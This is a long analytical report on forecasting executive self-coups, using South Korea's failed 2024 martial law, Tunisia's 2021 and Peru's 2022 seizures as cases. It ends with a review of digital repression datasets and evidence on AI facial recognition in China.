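On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to stop the National Assembly from overturning it. The attempt collapsed in about six hours. South Korea is rich, holds competitive elections and has a Constitutional Court that removed a president in 2017, so a forecaster would have judged it a fairly safe democracy based on the usual conditions.

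### The night of 3 December

The Democratic Party, led by Lee Jae-myung, controlled the Assembly and had pushed to cut Yoon's 2025 budget and impeach a string of his officials. At about 10 p.m. Yoon called eleven senior officials to his office. Most of them raised concerns in a meeting that lasted some 20 minutes, according to Korea Pro's *Timeline* (2024). Several later testified that he had informed them of a decision instead of asking for their views, according to Kim's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

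The constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members demand that. Lawmakers therefore had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:23 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law in a six-minute televised address |
| 10:45 p.m. | The Democratic Party summons its lawmakers; Han Dong-hoon, leader of Yoon's own party, calls the declaration wrong |
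| 11:04 p.m. | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly |
| About 11:25 p.m. | The army chief of staff, now martial law commander, issues a decree |
| 12:07 a.m. | Soldiers enter the Assembly's grounds |
| 12:24 or 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers smash a window and enter the main building |
| About 1 a.m. | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it |

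Korea Pro gives the later time for the broken window and The Korea Times (2024) the earlier one.

The decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own meetings, put the press under military control and allowed arrests without a warrant. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how Lee livestreamed his journey to the Assembly, urged citizens to come and climbed a fence to get in. Inside, aides blocked the hallways with furniture. Of the 190 lawmakers who voted to lift martial law, 172 belonged to the opposition and 18 to Yoon's party. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the opposition members alone were enough for a majority. After the vote, the Defence Ministry still said it would keep martial law in force until the president ordered otherwise, and he took more than three hours to do so.

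Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission because Yoon suspected fraud in past elections. They took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

### Removal and trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, after a first motion had failed to reach a vote. On 4 April 2025 all eight justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. According to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the court found that he had ordered commanders to break down the Assembly's doors and drag out the people inside. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had told military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and party leaders.

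Yoon argued that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition's abuse of its powers. The justices replied that this was not a lawful purpose for declaring martial law, and that he had in any case used troops to obstruct the Assembly. They said the Assembly was able to vote quickly to demand an end to martial law because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Lee won the early presidential election in June 2025.

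The criminal courts have dealt with the events of that night in several cases. The table shows Yoon's three main convictions, as reported by Kim and two 2026 articles in The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* and *Special counsel seeks 30-year term for ex-president over NK drone incursion*.

| Conviction | Sentence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
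| Leading an insurrection | Life, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027; prosecutors want the death penalty |
| Sending drones to Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke a clash and create a pretext | 30 years, June 2026 | Under appeal |
| Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | 7 years | Final since July 2026 |

Kim Yong-hyun received a 30-year prison sentence for his part in the insurrection. In November 2026 the Supreme Court called the declaration unconstitutional and illegal, but it sent former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction back to the appeals court. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the majority held that prosecutors had not proved Han meant to subvert the constitution before Yoon went on air.

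### What a forecaster could see in November 2024

V-Dem's public data already showed a warning sign in April 2024, when *State of the world 2023* (2024) listed South Korea among 42 countries in an ongoing autocratization episode. Its decline was also among the ten largest that had followed a period of democratic improvement, though V-Dem still classed the country as a liberal democracy.

This was a weak warning of what happened in December. The same list included 14 other countries that were still democracies, and it gave no reason to expect soldiers to enter parliament in any of them. It could also mislead, because a forecaster who applied the 80 percent breakdown rate the article cited would have expected a slow slide into autocracy. Instead, there was a sudden attempt to seize power, which failed, and the country remained a democracy.

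V-Dem's risk rankings were out of date. The last ones covered 2022–2023, so their window had closed eleven months earlier.

Most of the slow-moving conditions suggested that South Korea was at low risk. It had high incomes and had been a democracy for 37 years, although wealth had not prevented the two South Korean declines on van Lit's list. The warning signs were a hostile legislature, a bitter contest between the two main parties and investigations that threatened the president's family. Yoon had vetoed three bills for a special investigation of his wife, and on 8 November his approval rating fell to a record low of 17 percent.

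The opposition had meanwhile accused the government of planning almost exactly what happened. On 1 September 2024 Lee raised the suspicion, in a live broadcast, that the government was preparing martial law and planned to arrest the lawmakers who could vote it down. The next day Democratic Party members, worried by reports of informal meetings among men from Yoon's old high school who held military and ministerial posts, questioned Kim Yong-hyun, then the nominee for defence minister, about the same rumours. Kim dismissed the questions as lies and propaganda and said the military would not obey such an order anyway. Prime Minister Han also denied the plan. On 4 December a defence ministry official said that Kim had proposed martial law to Yoon.

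### When the planning began

Courts disagree about whether a plan for martial law existed in September. The dispute concerns a handwritten notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former head of military intelligence. It sets out steps from the declaration of martial law to the detention of opponents and changes to the political system. Noh says he was only jotting down ideas.

The judges who sentenced Yoon to life gave the notebook no weight, because they found it crude and could not tell when Noh wrote it. They concluded that Yoon acted on impulse and told Kim to prepare around 1 December, two days before the declaration. The judge in the trial of the former justice minister accepted the notebook, partly because its entries on travel bans and detention facilities matched instructions the minister received on the night of the declaration. Seoul Shinmun's *‘노상원 수첩’ 인정한 법원… “尹, 국보위 같은 기구로 개헌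 시도* (2026) reports that this court dated the preparations to 2023 and believed Yoon wanted an emergency legislative body to rewrite the constitution. OhmyNews' *'노상원 수첩', 이번 수사 실패하면 영구미제된다* reports that the special counsel dates the start of the preparations to before October 2023, while Yoon claims he had the idea between late November and 2 December 2024.

The drone conviction is hard to reconcile with the view that Yoon declared martial law on impulse in December, because it rests on a finding that he was already creating a pretext in October. However, the ruling is from a lower court and is under appeal.

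### Did the models have the wrong target?

V-Dem's systems and the coup models did not forecast self-coups, so they had not estimated the probability of one in South Korea. Djuve's models, which do forecast them, appeared only in 2025. The profession therefore made no forecast, which was as little help to someone who needed a warning as a wrong forecast would have been.

A model trained to predict self-coups might not have done better. To test this, a researcher could train one on self-coup attempts up to 2022, give it only the data available in November 2024, and see where South Korea ranks. If it ranked among the ten riskiest democracies, that would suggest the main problem was the lack of a model for self-coups. If it ranked fiftieth, the predictors would be at fault too, or the event would have been close to unpredictable. The researcher would have to choose the predictors without being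 influenced by Yoon's case, which is difficult now that everybody knows about the hostile legislature and the investigation of his wife.

### Was it a rare event with a correctly low probability?

In Chin and Wright's data, democracies had about 0.9 self-coup attempts per 100 country-years. At that rate, the world's 91 democracies would have about 0.8 attempts a year. An attempt somewhere in 2024 was therefore no surprise, and a forecaster who gave South Korea a 1 percent chance may have been right.

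This defence is inadequate because it fits any outcome. A single event can't refute a probability unless the probability was zero, so we have to judge forecasters on all their forecasts, including those for countries where nothing happened. Suppose South Korea had the only self-coup attempt among the 91 democracies in 2024, and compare three forecasters who wrote down their probabilities beforehand.

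| Forecast | Attempts expected | Probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every democracy | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| 5% for every democracy | 4.6 | 0.05% |
| 5% for ten democracies, including South Korea, and 0.5% for the other 81 | 0.9 | 2.1% |

The last column is the product of the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened in each of the 91 countries. The forecaster who said 5 percent everywhere gave South Korea five times the probability that the first one did, but still scores about eight times worse because they also gave 5 percent to the 90 countries where no attempt happened. The selective forecaster expected no more attempts in total than the first, but assigned more of the risk to South Korea and scores about five times better.

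A factor of five is modest evidence. Someone who gave a one in ten chance that the selective list was better than a uniform 1 percent should raise that to a little over one in three. The evidence counts only if the forecaster fixed the list in advance, because anyone can now write a list of ten countries that includes South Korea.

Checking whether 1 percent is the right average takes years of data. Over ten years, 91 democracies would be expected to have about nine attempts at a yearly rate of 1 percent and about 18 at 2 percent, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the two rates apart. Even then, the count would not show that the average applied to South Korea.

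A forecaster might also have concluded that Yoon would not attempt a self-coup because it would probably fail. Most recorded self-coups succeed, but the opposition had the votes to cancel this one and Yoon was extremely unpopular. Expecting failure was reasonable, but forecasters could easily repeat the mistake of assuming that a leader will not try something likely to fail. A leader acts on his own estimate of his chances, which may be wrong.

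### Was the signal private?

If the court that sentenced Yoon to life is right, there was almost nothing to detect in November, because he did not give the order until 1 December. If the special counsel is right, a small group had been preparing for over a year, and the opposition's accusation in September suggests that some of this leaked. The information would then have been partly public, but hard to distinguish from the usual claims in a country where the parties routinely accuse each other of plotting against democracy.

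How much the accusation should have moved a forecast depends on how often oppositions make such accusations when no plot exists. Suppose that a president who is planning martial law provokes a specific public accusation half the time. If presidents with no such plan provoke one 5 percent of the time, the accusation raises a 1 percent risk to about 9 percent. If they provoke one 25 percent of the time, it raises the risk only to 2 percent. Nobody seems to have counted these accusations, but a researcher could search the news in every democracy over the past 20 years for claims that the leader was about to declare martial law or close parliament, and then check how many came true. Kim's denial should have counted for little, since a nominee would have denied the accusation whether or not it was true.

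The appeal ruling due in January 2027 may clarify when the planning began. If the court finds that the preparation was long, that would weaken the claim that no warning was possible. But a model built on yearly country scores would still not have detected the plan, because secret planning does not change those scores.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence so far favours a combination of them. None of the public systems produced forecasts for this kind of event. Even a good forecast would probably have put South Korea's risk at a few percent at most, and the most specific public clue was an accusation whose reliability nobody had measured.

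### What the datasets recorded

International IDEA's *Parliament swiftly overturns president's martial law decree* (2024) gives the event's date and actor in a monthly record. Chin and Wright list it as a self-coup attempt, and it meets the Cline Center's definition of one, but lists of ordinary coups leave it out. Zhu's coding would depend on whether Yoon wanted to stay in office longer. The constitution limits presidents to one five-year term, so the finding that Yoon meant to rewrite it could matter, but that intent alone does not prove that he planned to extend his own term.

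The yearly scores are harder to interpret. *Democracy Report 2025* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2025) classes South Korea as an electoral democracy for 2024, one category lower than in the previous year's release, but marks that it might still belong in the higher one. If V-Dem's newer data also rate South Korea as a liberal democracy for 2023, this was an adverse regime transition, the event that V-Dem's discontinued system was built to predict. But part of the difference may come from V-Dem's yearly revision of its scores. The category also summarises a whole year, so it doesn't show how much the six hours of martial law in December contributed.

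V-Dem's episodes data do not seem to reflect the attempt. In them, South Korea's decline ends in 2023, which implies that the Electoral Democracy Index did not fall by 0.01 or more in 2024. This result and the country's regime category can both be right, because the category also depends on the rule of law and checks on the executive.

A modeller who trained only on the episodes would therefore label South Korea's decline as over by 2024, the year its president sent troops into parliament. Adding the event from a self-coup list corrects the label, but the modeller still has to choose the predictors. Those measured in November 2024 would include Yoon's 17 percent approval rating and the fight over the budget. If Yoon had begun preparing in 2023, both came after the decision they are supposed to predict.

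## Tunisia 2021 and Peru 2022: why one seizure succeeded and the other failed

President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament on 25 July 2021, and five years later he was still governing. President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on 7 December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress, and he was in custody by that evening. Both were outsiders who had recently won an election and faced a legislature they could not control. Castillo got no soldiers into the parliament building, whereas Yoon did in his own failed attempt in South Korea.

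### Tunisia

Saied, a constitutional law scholar without a party, won a free and fair election in 2019. The 2014 constitution made him share executive power with a prime minister who answered to parliament. Parliament had become more fragmented with each election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and the parties had failed to deal with the social and economic problems behind the revolution of 2010–2011. MERIP (2021), a magazine about the Middle East, describes a common belief that democracy had become a closed contest among self-interested parties. By the summer of 2021 the economy was also deteriorating, and Tunisia had the most Covid-19 cases per head in Africa, according to Yerkes (2026) in *Five Years After His Power Grab, Tunisia’s President Has Only Achieved Failure*.

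On the evening of 25 July, Saied froze parliament and dismissed Prime Minister Hichem Mechichi. He cited Article 80 of the constitution, which lets the president take exceptional measures when the country is in imminent danger. The same article requires parliament to stay in permanent session until the danger has passed, so DAWN's *Saied's Textbook Self-Coup in Tunisia* concludes that he broke the article he invoked. The army shut the parliament building on his orders.

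Only the prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, and the speaker of parliament, Rached Ghannouchi, had a claim to stop Saied. Wikipedia's *2021 Tunisian self coup* reports that Ghannouchi called the move a "full-fledged coup" and promised to convene parliament anyway. But Mechichi said the next day that he would hand over power to whomever the president chose, and many Tunisians supported Saied.

Yerkes writes that within a year Saied had fired nearly the whole cabinet, arrested dozens of opponents, dissolved the council that oversaw the judges, dismissed 57 judges and rewritten the constitution. He put the new constitution to a referendum on 25 July 2022, exactly a year after the suspension, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Tunisia, Turkey, and the New Authoritarian Playbook*. Nawaat, a Tunisian news site, calls his approach gradual, sequential and legalistic. The suspension was a self-coup,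 but Saied gained most of his new power through the decrees that followed, which look more like executive aggrandizement.

Saied later won re-election after nearly every possible challenger had been jailed, gone into exile or been barred from running. By August 2026 growth and public debt were worse than in 2021, and inflation and unemployment were no better. Thousands marched in Tunis on the fifth anniversary of his seizure of power to demand his resignation, but Yerkes expects the status quo to hold for now. His term should end in 2029, and he has no party or obvious successor.

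### Peru

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher, narrowly won the presidency in 2021 and never had a majority in the 130-seat Congress. By December 2022 he was on his fifth cabinet. The attorney general's office had accused him of leading a criminal organisation, influence peddling and collusion, according to LatinNews. Congress had twice tried to remove him for "permanent moral incapacity", and a third vote was hours away. According to PBS's *Peru's president dissolves Congress, lawmakers votes to replace him with VP*, it wasn't clear that his opponents had the 87 votes needed to remove him.

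Castillo announced on television that he would rule by decree until a new Congress was in place. Andina's *Peru* (2022) adds that he ordered a curfew from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., declared the courts and the prosecutors' office "under reorganization", and gave owners of illegal weapons 72 hours to hand them in. Article 134 of Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only if it has censured or refused confidence in two cabinets, and Congress had not done so.

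Castillo's government fell apart within hours. The ministers who resigned included the finance minister and the prime minister, Betssy Chávez (AS/COA, *Primer*). The armed forces and police issued a joint statement setting out the conditions in Article 134 (quoted in The Rio Times, *Peruvian armed forces reject coup d'état by leftist president Pedro Castillo*). The Constitutional Court called the dissolution a coup, and its president said that Congress must summon Vice President Dina Boluarte to take over (Lewis, *PERU*). Congress then removed Castillo with 101 votes (International IDEA, *Peru*, 2022). Police arrested him before he could reach the Mexican embassy, where he says he was only taking his family.

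Thousands of Peruvians then protested and demanded early elections. Boluarte declared a state of emergency on 14 December, and by 30 December the ombudsman's office had counted 22 civilian deaths, according to Human Rights Watch.

The trial ended in November 2025. La Razón's *Expresidente peruano recibe dura condena por rebelión* (2025) reports that the judges voted two to one to sentence Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days for conspiracy to rebel. They rejected the charge of rebellion itself, for which prosecutors had sought a 34-year sentence. They found that Castillo, Chávez and the adviser Aníbal Torres had met at the presidential palace the night before to prepare the speech.

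Castillo's conviction may not last. The prosecutor dropped the conspiracy charge before the trial, and the judges restored it two months before their verdict, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). In October 2026 the Supreme Court admitted the appeals and asked prosecutors when and why they had dropped the charge, as Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* reports. The Rio Times' *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026) mentions an unconfirmed press report that the court expects to annul the verdict, which would mean a new trial.

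Congress may have broken rules too. In June 2026 a United Nations working group called Castillo's detention arbitrary and found that Congress had brought the vote forward without the required 26 signatures and without notifying him, according to Infobae's *Se frustra sesión de la Corte Suprema* (2026). In August a Lima judge refused to free him, holding that the UN opinion did not bind Peru, according to La República's *Pedro Castillo pide participar en audiencia de la Corte Suprema para declarar* (2026). She also relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that the emergency had justified skipping the usual procedure for lifting his immunity.

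These rulings should not change how a self-coup dataset codes the case, because Castillo made the announcement on live television. A coder who relied on criminal verdicts would have to wait for the appeal, and perhaps a second trial.

### Comparing the causes

| Possible cause | Tunisia | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Army and police | Shut parliament on the president's orders | Refused within hours |
| The president's popularity | High | Low, though Congress was less popular still |
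| Legal pretext | Article 80 allowed emergency measures, but not a closed parliament | Castillo met none of the conditions in Article 134 |
| Constitutional court | In the constitution, but never set up | Called the move a coup the same day |
| Preparation | Favours to the army beforehand | Speech prepared the night before |
| Cabinet and parliament | The prime minister gave way | Ministers resigned and 101 of 130 members voted for removal |
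| Foreign governments | Weak criticism from the West | Four Latin American governments backed Castillo |

GIGA, a German research institute, describes a consensus among scholars that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) argues that powerful, politicized armies more often stage coups of their own, while weak and apolitical ones more often help a president carry out his. A neglected army has more to gain from a president's favours. Before July 2021, Saied made a military doctor health minister, put the army in charge of the pandemic response and promoted its top officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held. Officers who are used to obeying civilians may also think it improper to refuse. One Tunisian general asked Grewal whether calling Saied's order unconstitutional would not itself have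 been an intervention in politics.

If Grewal is right, an obedient army lowers the risk of a coup but raises the chance that a self-coup succeeds. His theory explains Peru less well, because the army there backed Fujimori in 1992 but refused Castillo thirty years later. The army may have changed, since Peruvian courts had by then jailed Fujimori and the general who commanded his army, which gave officers a reason to be careful. A simpler explanation is that Fujimori secured the army's support first, as LatinNews says, and Castillo didn't.

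Sources disagree about whether Castillo still had an army commander when he spoke. LatinNews reports that General Walter Córdova resigned unexpectedly some hours before the address, whereas The Christian Science Monitor's *Peru President Castillo impeached after moving to dissolve Congress* reports that he resigned after it. If he resigned before the address, that was a public warning sign, but it came only a few hours ahead.

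The legal rules probably influenced the officers. Peru's rule depends on how many cabinets Congress has brought down, which anyone can count, and the officers could cite it in a short public statement. Tunisia's Article 80 depends on a judgement about "imminent danger", and the country had no constitutional court to make that judgement because parliament had never agreed on its members. In September 2019 Peru's President Martín Vizcarra dissolved a hostile Congress, arguing that it had in effect refused him a vote of confidence. The armed forces supported him, and the Constitutional Court later ruled the dissolution lawful. Peru had the same constitution in 2019 and 2022, so Vizcarra's defensible legal claim may explain why he succeeded and Castillo failed, although Vizcarra was also popular and Castillo wasn't.

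A court can do little to stop a president who has the army's support, as in Peru in 1992, when no judge stopped Fujimori. Peru's Constitutional Court mattered in 2022 because it gave officers, ministers and legislators the same public answer on the same day about whether Castillo's attempt to dissolve Congress was legal.

Divisions in parliament are only a limited explanation for the different outcomes, because Peru's Congress was badly fragmented too. Castillo's announcement seems to have united it. His opponents might not have had the 87 votes needed to remove him that morning, but by the afternoon they had 101. Congress was also already due to vote on his removal that day, so it didn't have to call a session or draft a motion.

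Foreign governments had little effect on either outcome on the day. Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia and Mexico expressed support for Castillo, but the army and Congress had already decided against him. Foreign pressure might have mattered later in Tunisia, but the United States halved its military aid only gradually, and the State Department kept certifying that the Tunisian army was apolitical. Grewal contrasts this with Brazil in 2022, where American pressure before any attempt reportedly persuaded the generals not to back President Jair Bolsonaro. Continued aid may even help the leader. Goldsmith finds that countries receiving more international economic aid after a self-coup tend to be less likely to hold competitive elections.

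Two cases aren't enough to rank these causes. Saied had the advantage in six of the seven rows of the table, so any of those six could explain the results equally well. Adding three more cases helps a little. Fujimori in 1992 and Vizcarra in 2019 were both far more popular than the Congresses they closed, while Yoon was very unpopular and failed. Across these five cases, the president's popularity separates success from failure at least as well as the army's stance does. Popularity would also be more useful to a forecaster, since pollsters measure it every month, whereas an army may not show its position until it receives the order. But five cases chosen after the fact are weak evidence, and popularity may work mainly by making officers more willing to obey.

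### Separate forecasts for the attempt and its success

On the day of his attempt, Castillo faced a removal vote and several criminal investigations, which would have pushed him to act whether or not the army supported him. A model of whether leaders attempt a seizure should therefore include hostile legislatures and approaching prosecutions. The army's loyalty, the president's popularity and the clarity of the law belong mainly in a model of whether attempts succeed, though a calculating leader will also consider them when deciding whether to try.

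Suppose a forecaster makes five-year estimates for two invented countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a successful self-coup | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of a failed self-coup | 1% | 16% |

Countries A and B both have a 4 percent chance of a successful self-coup. In country A an attempt is unlikely but would probably end democracy. Country B is four times as likely to see an attempt and sixteen times as likely to see a failed one, which can still be deadly, as Peru's protests showed. If either president goes on television to close parliament, the forecaster should immediately raise the chance of success from 4 percent to 80 percent in country A and to 20 percent in country B.

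A single model that predicts only successful self-coups can also miss a predictor that affects attempts and their success in opposite ways. If a hostile legislature doubles the chance of an attempt but halves the chance that it succeeds, the two effects cancel out and the model would show no effect.

### What the recorded success rates can support

More than four in five of the 46 self-coup attempts on Chin and Wright's list succeeded, so at most nine failed. By the rule of thumb of ten events per predictor, nine failures are too few to estimate the effect of even one cause, let alone seven. In Chin and Wright's reading, most failures happened when military and party elites defected, often because of mass protests.

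Zhu's list of term extensions has more failures, 23, and its success rate varies by region and method.

| Attempts in Zhu's data | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 of 110 | 79% |
| Africa | 43 of 51 | 84% |
| Latin America, to allow re-election | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Refusing to accept an election result | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Zhu also estimated separate models for attempts and for their success. His results only weakly support the idea that attempts and success have different causes, because a personalist regime was the strongest predictor of both. He estimated that a leader with a 60 percent chance of success in a democracy would have about a 97 percent chance in a personalist regime. Income, growth, political violence, population and the leader's age made no clear difference to success, but with so few failures the model could easily have missed a moderate effect. Saied's suspension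 of parliament and Castillo's attempt to dissolve Congress were not term extensions, so the causes of success may differ for events like these.

The success rate of about 80 percent also doesn't apply to leaders who haven't tried. Suppose 100 leaders would like to close parliament, and half have an 85 percent chance of success while the other half have a 20 percent chance. If 40 leaders from the first group try and only 5 from the second do, about 35 of the 45 attempts succeed, or 78 percent. But the average chance among all 100 leaders is only a little over 50 percent, and an attempt by one of the 55 who held back would usually fail.

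Leaders also usually lose office soon after a failed self-coup, which should discourage those with poor odds from trying. In Chin and Wright's data, only Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt, and he had to agree to an early election in which he would not stand. But a president who expects to lose office anyway has less to lose by trying. A forecaster should therefore start with a probability of success well below 80 percent when the attempt comes from a leader in Castillo's position.

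### How V-Dem's data registered the two cases

Tunisia's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell sharply after the self-coup. V-Dem published its data for 2021 in March 2022, about eight months after soldiers closed parliament. Slow declines take time to confirm, but a shock like this need not, because a fall of 0.10 in a country's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) in one year is enough to both start and confirm an episode of decline.

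The episodes data for later years are more misleading. Tunisia has a "technical" U-turn because elections resumed under Saied, while Peru's decline was still coded as ongoing in the 2026 edition. A modeller who used these data to judge the two self-coups might conclude that Tunisia had recovered and that Castillo had done lasting damage.

Peru's episode also began in 2021, the year before Castillo tried to dissolve Congress. A modeller who treated it as the record of his self-coup and measured the predictors a year before its onset would be describing Peru in 2020, before Castillo took office. The attempt model requires the date 7 December 2022 from a list of self-coups, with predictors from the preceding months. The success model requires the same date and a record of what the army, the ministers and Congress did that afternoon.

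## Digital repression and AI as inputs to the forecast

Yoon and Castillo failed partly because soldiers, police or ministers did not do what they wanted, and Saied succeeded because the army did what he wanted. Digital tools may reduce the number of people a leader has to rely on. Governments already use them against opponents through surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and online manipulation, and several datasets track this digital repression. Some researchers expect AI systems to do much of the work of soldiers and officials. No historical data can test that claim directly, so a forecaster has to judge the argument for it.

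### What the datasets measure

The Digital Society Project collects ratings on the politics of the internet from V-Dem's network of country experts, with scores from 2000 onwards for nearly every country. Five or more experts usually answer each question, such as how often a government shuts down the internet or how closely it monitors political posts (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Society Survey Codebook*). The codebook strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer experts, which occur mainly in small countries.

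*Digital Repression Index 2003-2022* (Feldstein 2023) gives two composite scores, one for repression and one for a state's capacity to carry it out. Feldstein's 2019 data on which governments use AI surveillance do not separate lawful from unlawful uses. Freedom House rates internet freedom each year in *Freedom on the Net*, and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, leads a coalition that counts internet shutdowns.

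| Measure | Coverage | First year | Main weakness for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Society Project | Nearly all countries | 2000 | Experts rated the early years long afterwards |
| Feldstein's repression and capacity scores | Worldwide | 2003 | The published series stops in 2022 |
| Freedom on the Net | About 70 countries | 2009, as a pilot | Leaves out more than half of the world's countries |
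| Access Now's shutdown counts | Worldwide | 2016 | A raw count treats a short local shutdown like a long national one |
| Feldstein's AI surveillance data | 176 countries | 2019 | Shows that a government has a tool, not what it does with it |

Shutdown counts are closest to the observable facts that Little and Meng prefer, because engineers can measure whether a network went down. The other measures depend more on judgement or on news coverage. The Digital Society Project's first scores appeared in 2019, so its ratings of earlier years carry the same risk of hindsight bias as V-Dem's older scores.

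### Capacity and use

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses separate indices for digital repression and the capacity for it, since a government may be able to shut down the internet and never do it. The repression index combines six of the Digital Society Project's questions, on filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, monitoring, censorship and state-controlled alternatives to social media. The capacity index combines four, on cyber security and on the ability to filter, shut down and regulate the internet. The experts who rated capacity had to ignore whether the government actually used its powers.

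The items within each index agree closely. On a common measure of this agreement, where 1 is the maximum, the repression index scores 0.94 and the capacity index 0.82. But the items would also agree if the same experts answered every question from a general impression of a government.

Between 2000 and 2017, the indices of digital repression and of the capacity for it rose in both democracies and dictatorships. Dictatorships had slightly more capacity on average and used far more repression. Some, such as Eritrea and Tajikistan, repressed more than their capacity would suggest, because shutting down a network takes little skill. Among 83 non-democratic regimes, Daminov found that some technologically advanced ones seldom used covert repression, while some less advanced ones used much more of it.

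A warning based on a government's digital capacity would fire in many safe countries, because governments build that capacity for ordinary reasons such as fighting fraud and protecting hospitals from hackers, and democracies use much less of it for repression than they could. Capacity could still give earlier warning than repression itself, since a government has to acquire a tool before it can misuse it. But experts may not learn that a government can block websites until it does so, and the capacity score would then rise at the same time as the repression score.

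Because surveillance has risen worldwide, data up to 2010 include few countries with today's levels, and a model trained on them might rate nearly all countries today as high risk. Ranking countries against one another within each year would avoid this.

### Whether digital repression leads or follows

Cambodia's digital repression followed a threat to its leader. Frantz and colleagues describe how Hun Sen's government kept the opposition out of the traditional media before the election of July 2013. Opponents organised online instead, and thousands of people protested against the fraudulent result. The government temporarily blocked Facebook in August 2013, created a "Cyber War Team" in late 2014 and passed a law in 2015 that gave it more control over telecoms companies. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. Hun Sen had already been in power for decades, so nobody could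 have used these measures to forecast his seizure of power.

Frantz and colleagues then tested the pattern across dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, comparing each regime with itself over time. They measured repression a year before each outcome, because experts who rate a year already know how it ended. For example, after Tunisia's dictator fell in 2011, the experts lowered its repression score for all of that year.

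| Outcome | Yearly average | Change with one more unit of digital repression |
|---|---|---|
| At least one anti-government protest | 58% | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |
| Collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | About 1.3 percentage points lower |
| Collapse, comparing each regime with itself | 3.7% | Close to zero |

One unit on the repression index is a large change, slightly more than a standard deviation. The result for protests is fairly solid, but the result for survival is weak. Although regimes that repressed more online were less likely to collapse than those that repressed less, a regime that increased its repression did not become safer. The difference between regimes also stopped being statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard methods. Their data contain only 41 collapses, enough for about four predictors by the rule of thumb of ten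 events per predictor, and their model has at least six.

Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia has the third-highest average score of the dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues rank, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011.

These results concern dictators who already hold power, but a forecaster of power grabs mostly wants to know about elected leaders. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* points out that digital repression also occurs outside dictatorships, and *Digital Authoritarianism*, a preprint, uses the Digital Society Project's scores to study how elected governments come to adopt it. Before adding these scores to a model of democracies, a forecaster would need a test of whether online repression by an elected leader precedes a takeover, which is a different question from why governments repress people online.

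Digital repression mainly targets the media and civil society. Sato and colleagues found that these decline after parliament and the courts, so the scores would often move late. If Hellmeier and colleagues are right that governments attack the media and civil society first, online censorship could be an early sign.

A modeller could test this with van Lit's list of democratic declines that elected leaders caused. About 35 began between 2000 and 2021, at roughly 1.6 a year, which is enough for only three or four predictors. Digital repression would have to replace another predictor, such as income or the strength of the courts. Pessimistic experts would also be a problem, because the same network supplies both the democracy scores and the digital repression scores. Counts of internet shutdowns would avoid that problem, but they begin only in 2016.

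### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from Chinese cities. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local government purchasing records. These records include 28,023 contracts between public security agencies, mostly police, and firms that make facial-recognition software.

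Police bought more of it after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases increased much less before unrest, so police were mainly reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by measuring how much unrest followed weather that makes people more likely to protest. They used weather because police cannot influence it. Simply comparing cities with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, since police bought most where they expected trouble. Where police had bought little facial recognition, such weather led to more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller, and where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, it was roughly half as large.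 Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies had bought.

The main estimate is only moderately precise, reaching significance at the 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the model and only at the 10 percent level in the other two. The unrest data come from news reports, so they would miss a protest that the police kept out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes it less likely that missing protests explain the whole result. They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

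About a year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence on whether AI reduces the number of people a government needs for political control. The reduction was in new hiring, and officers still had to interpret the software's output while others, presumably, made the arrests.

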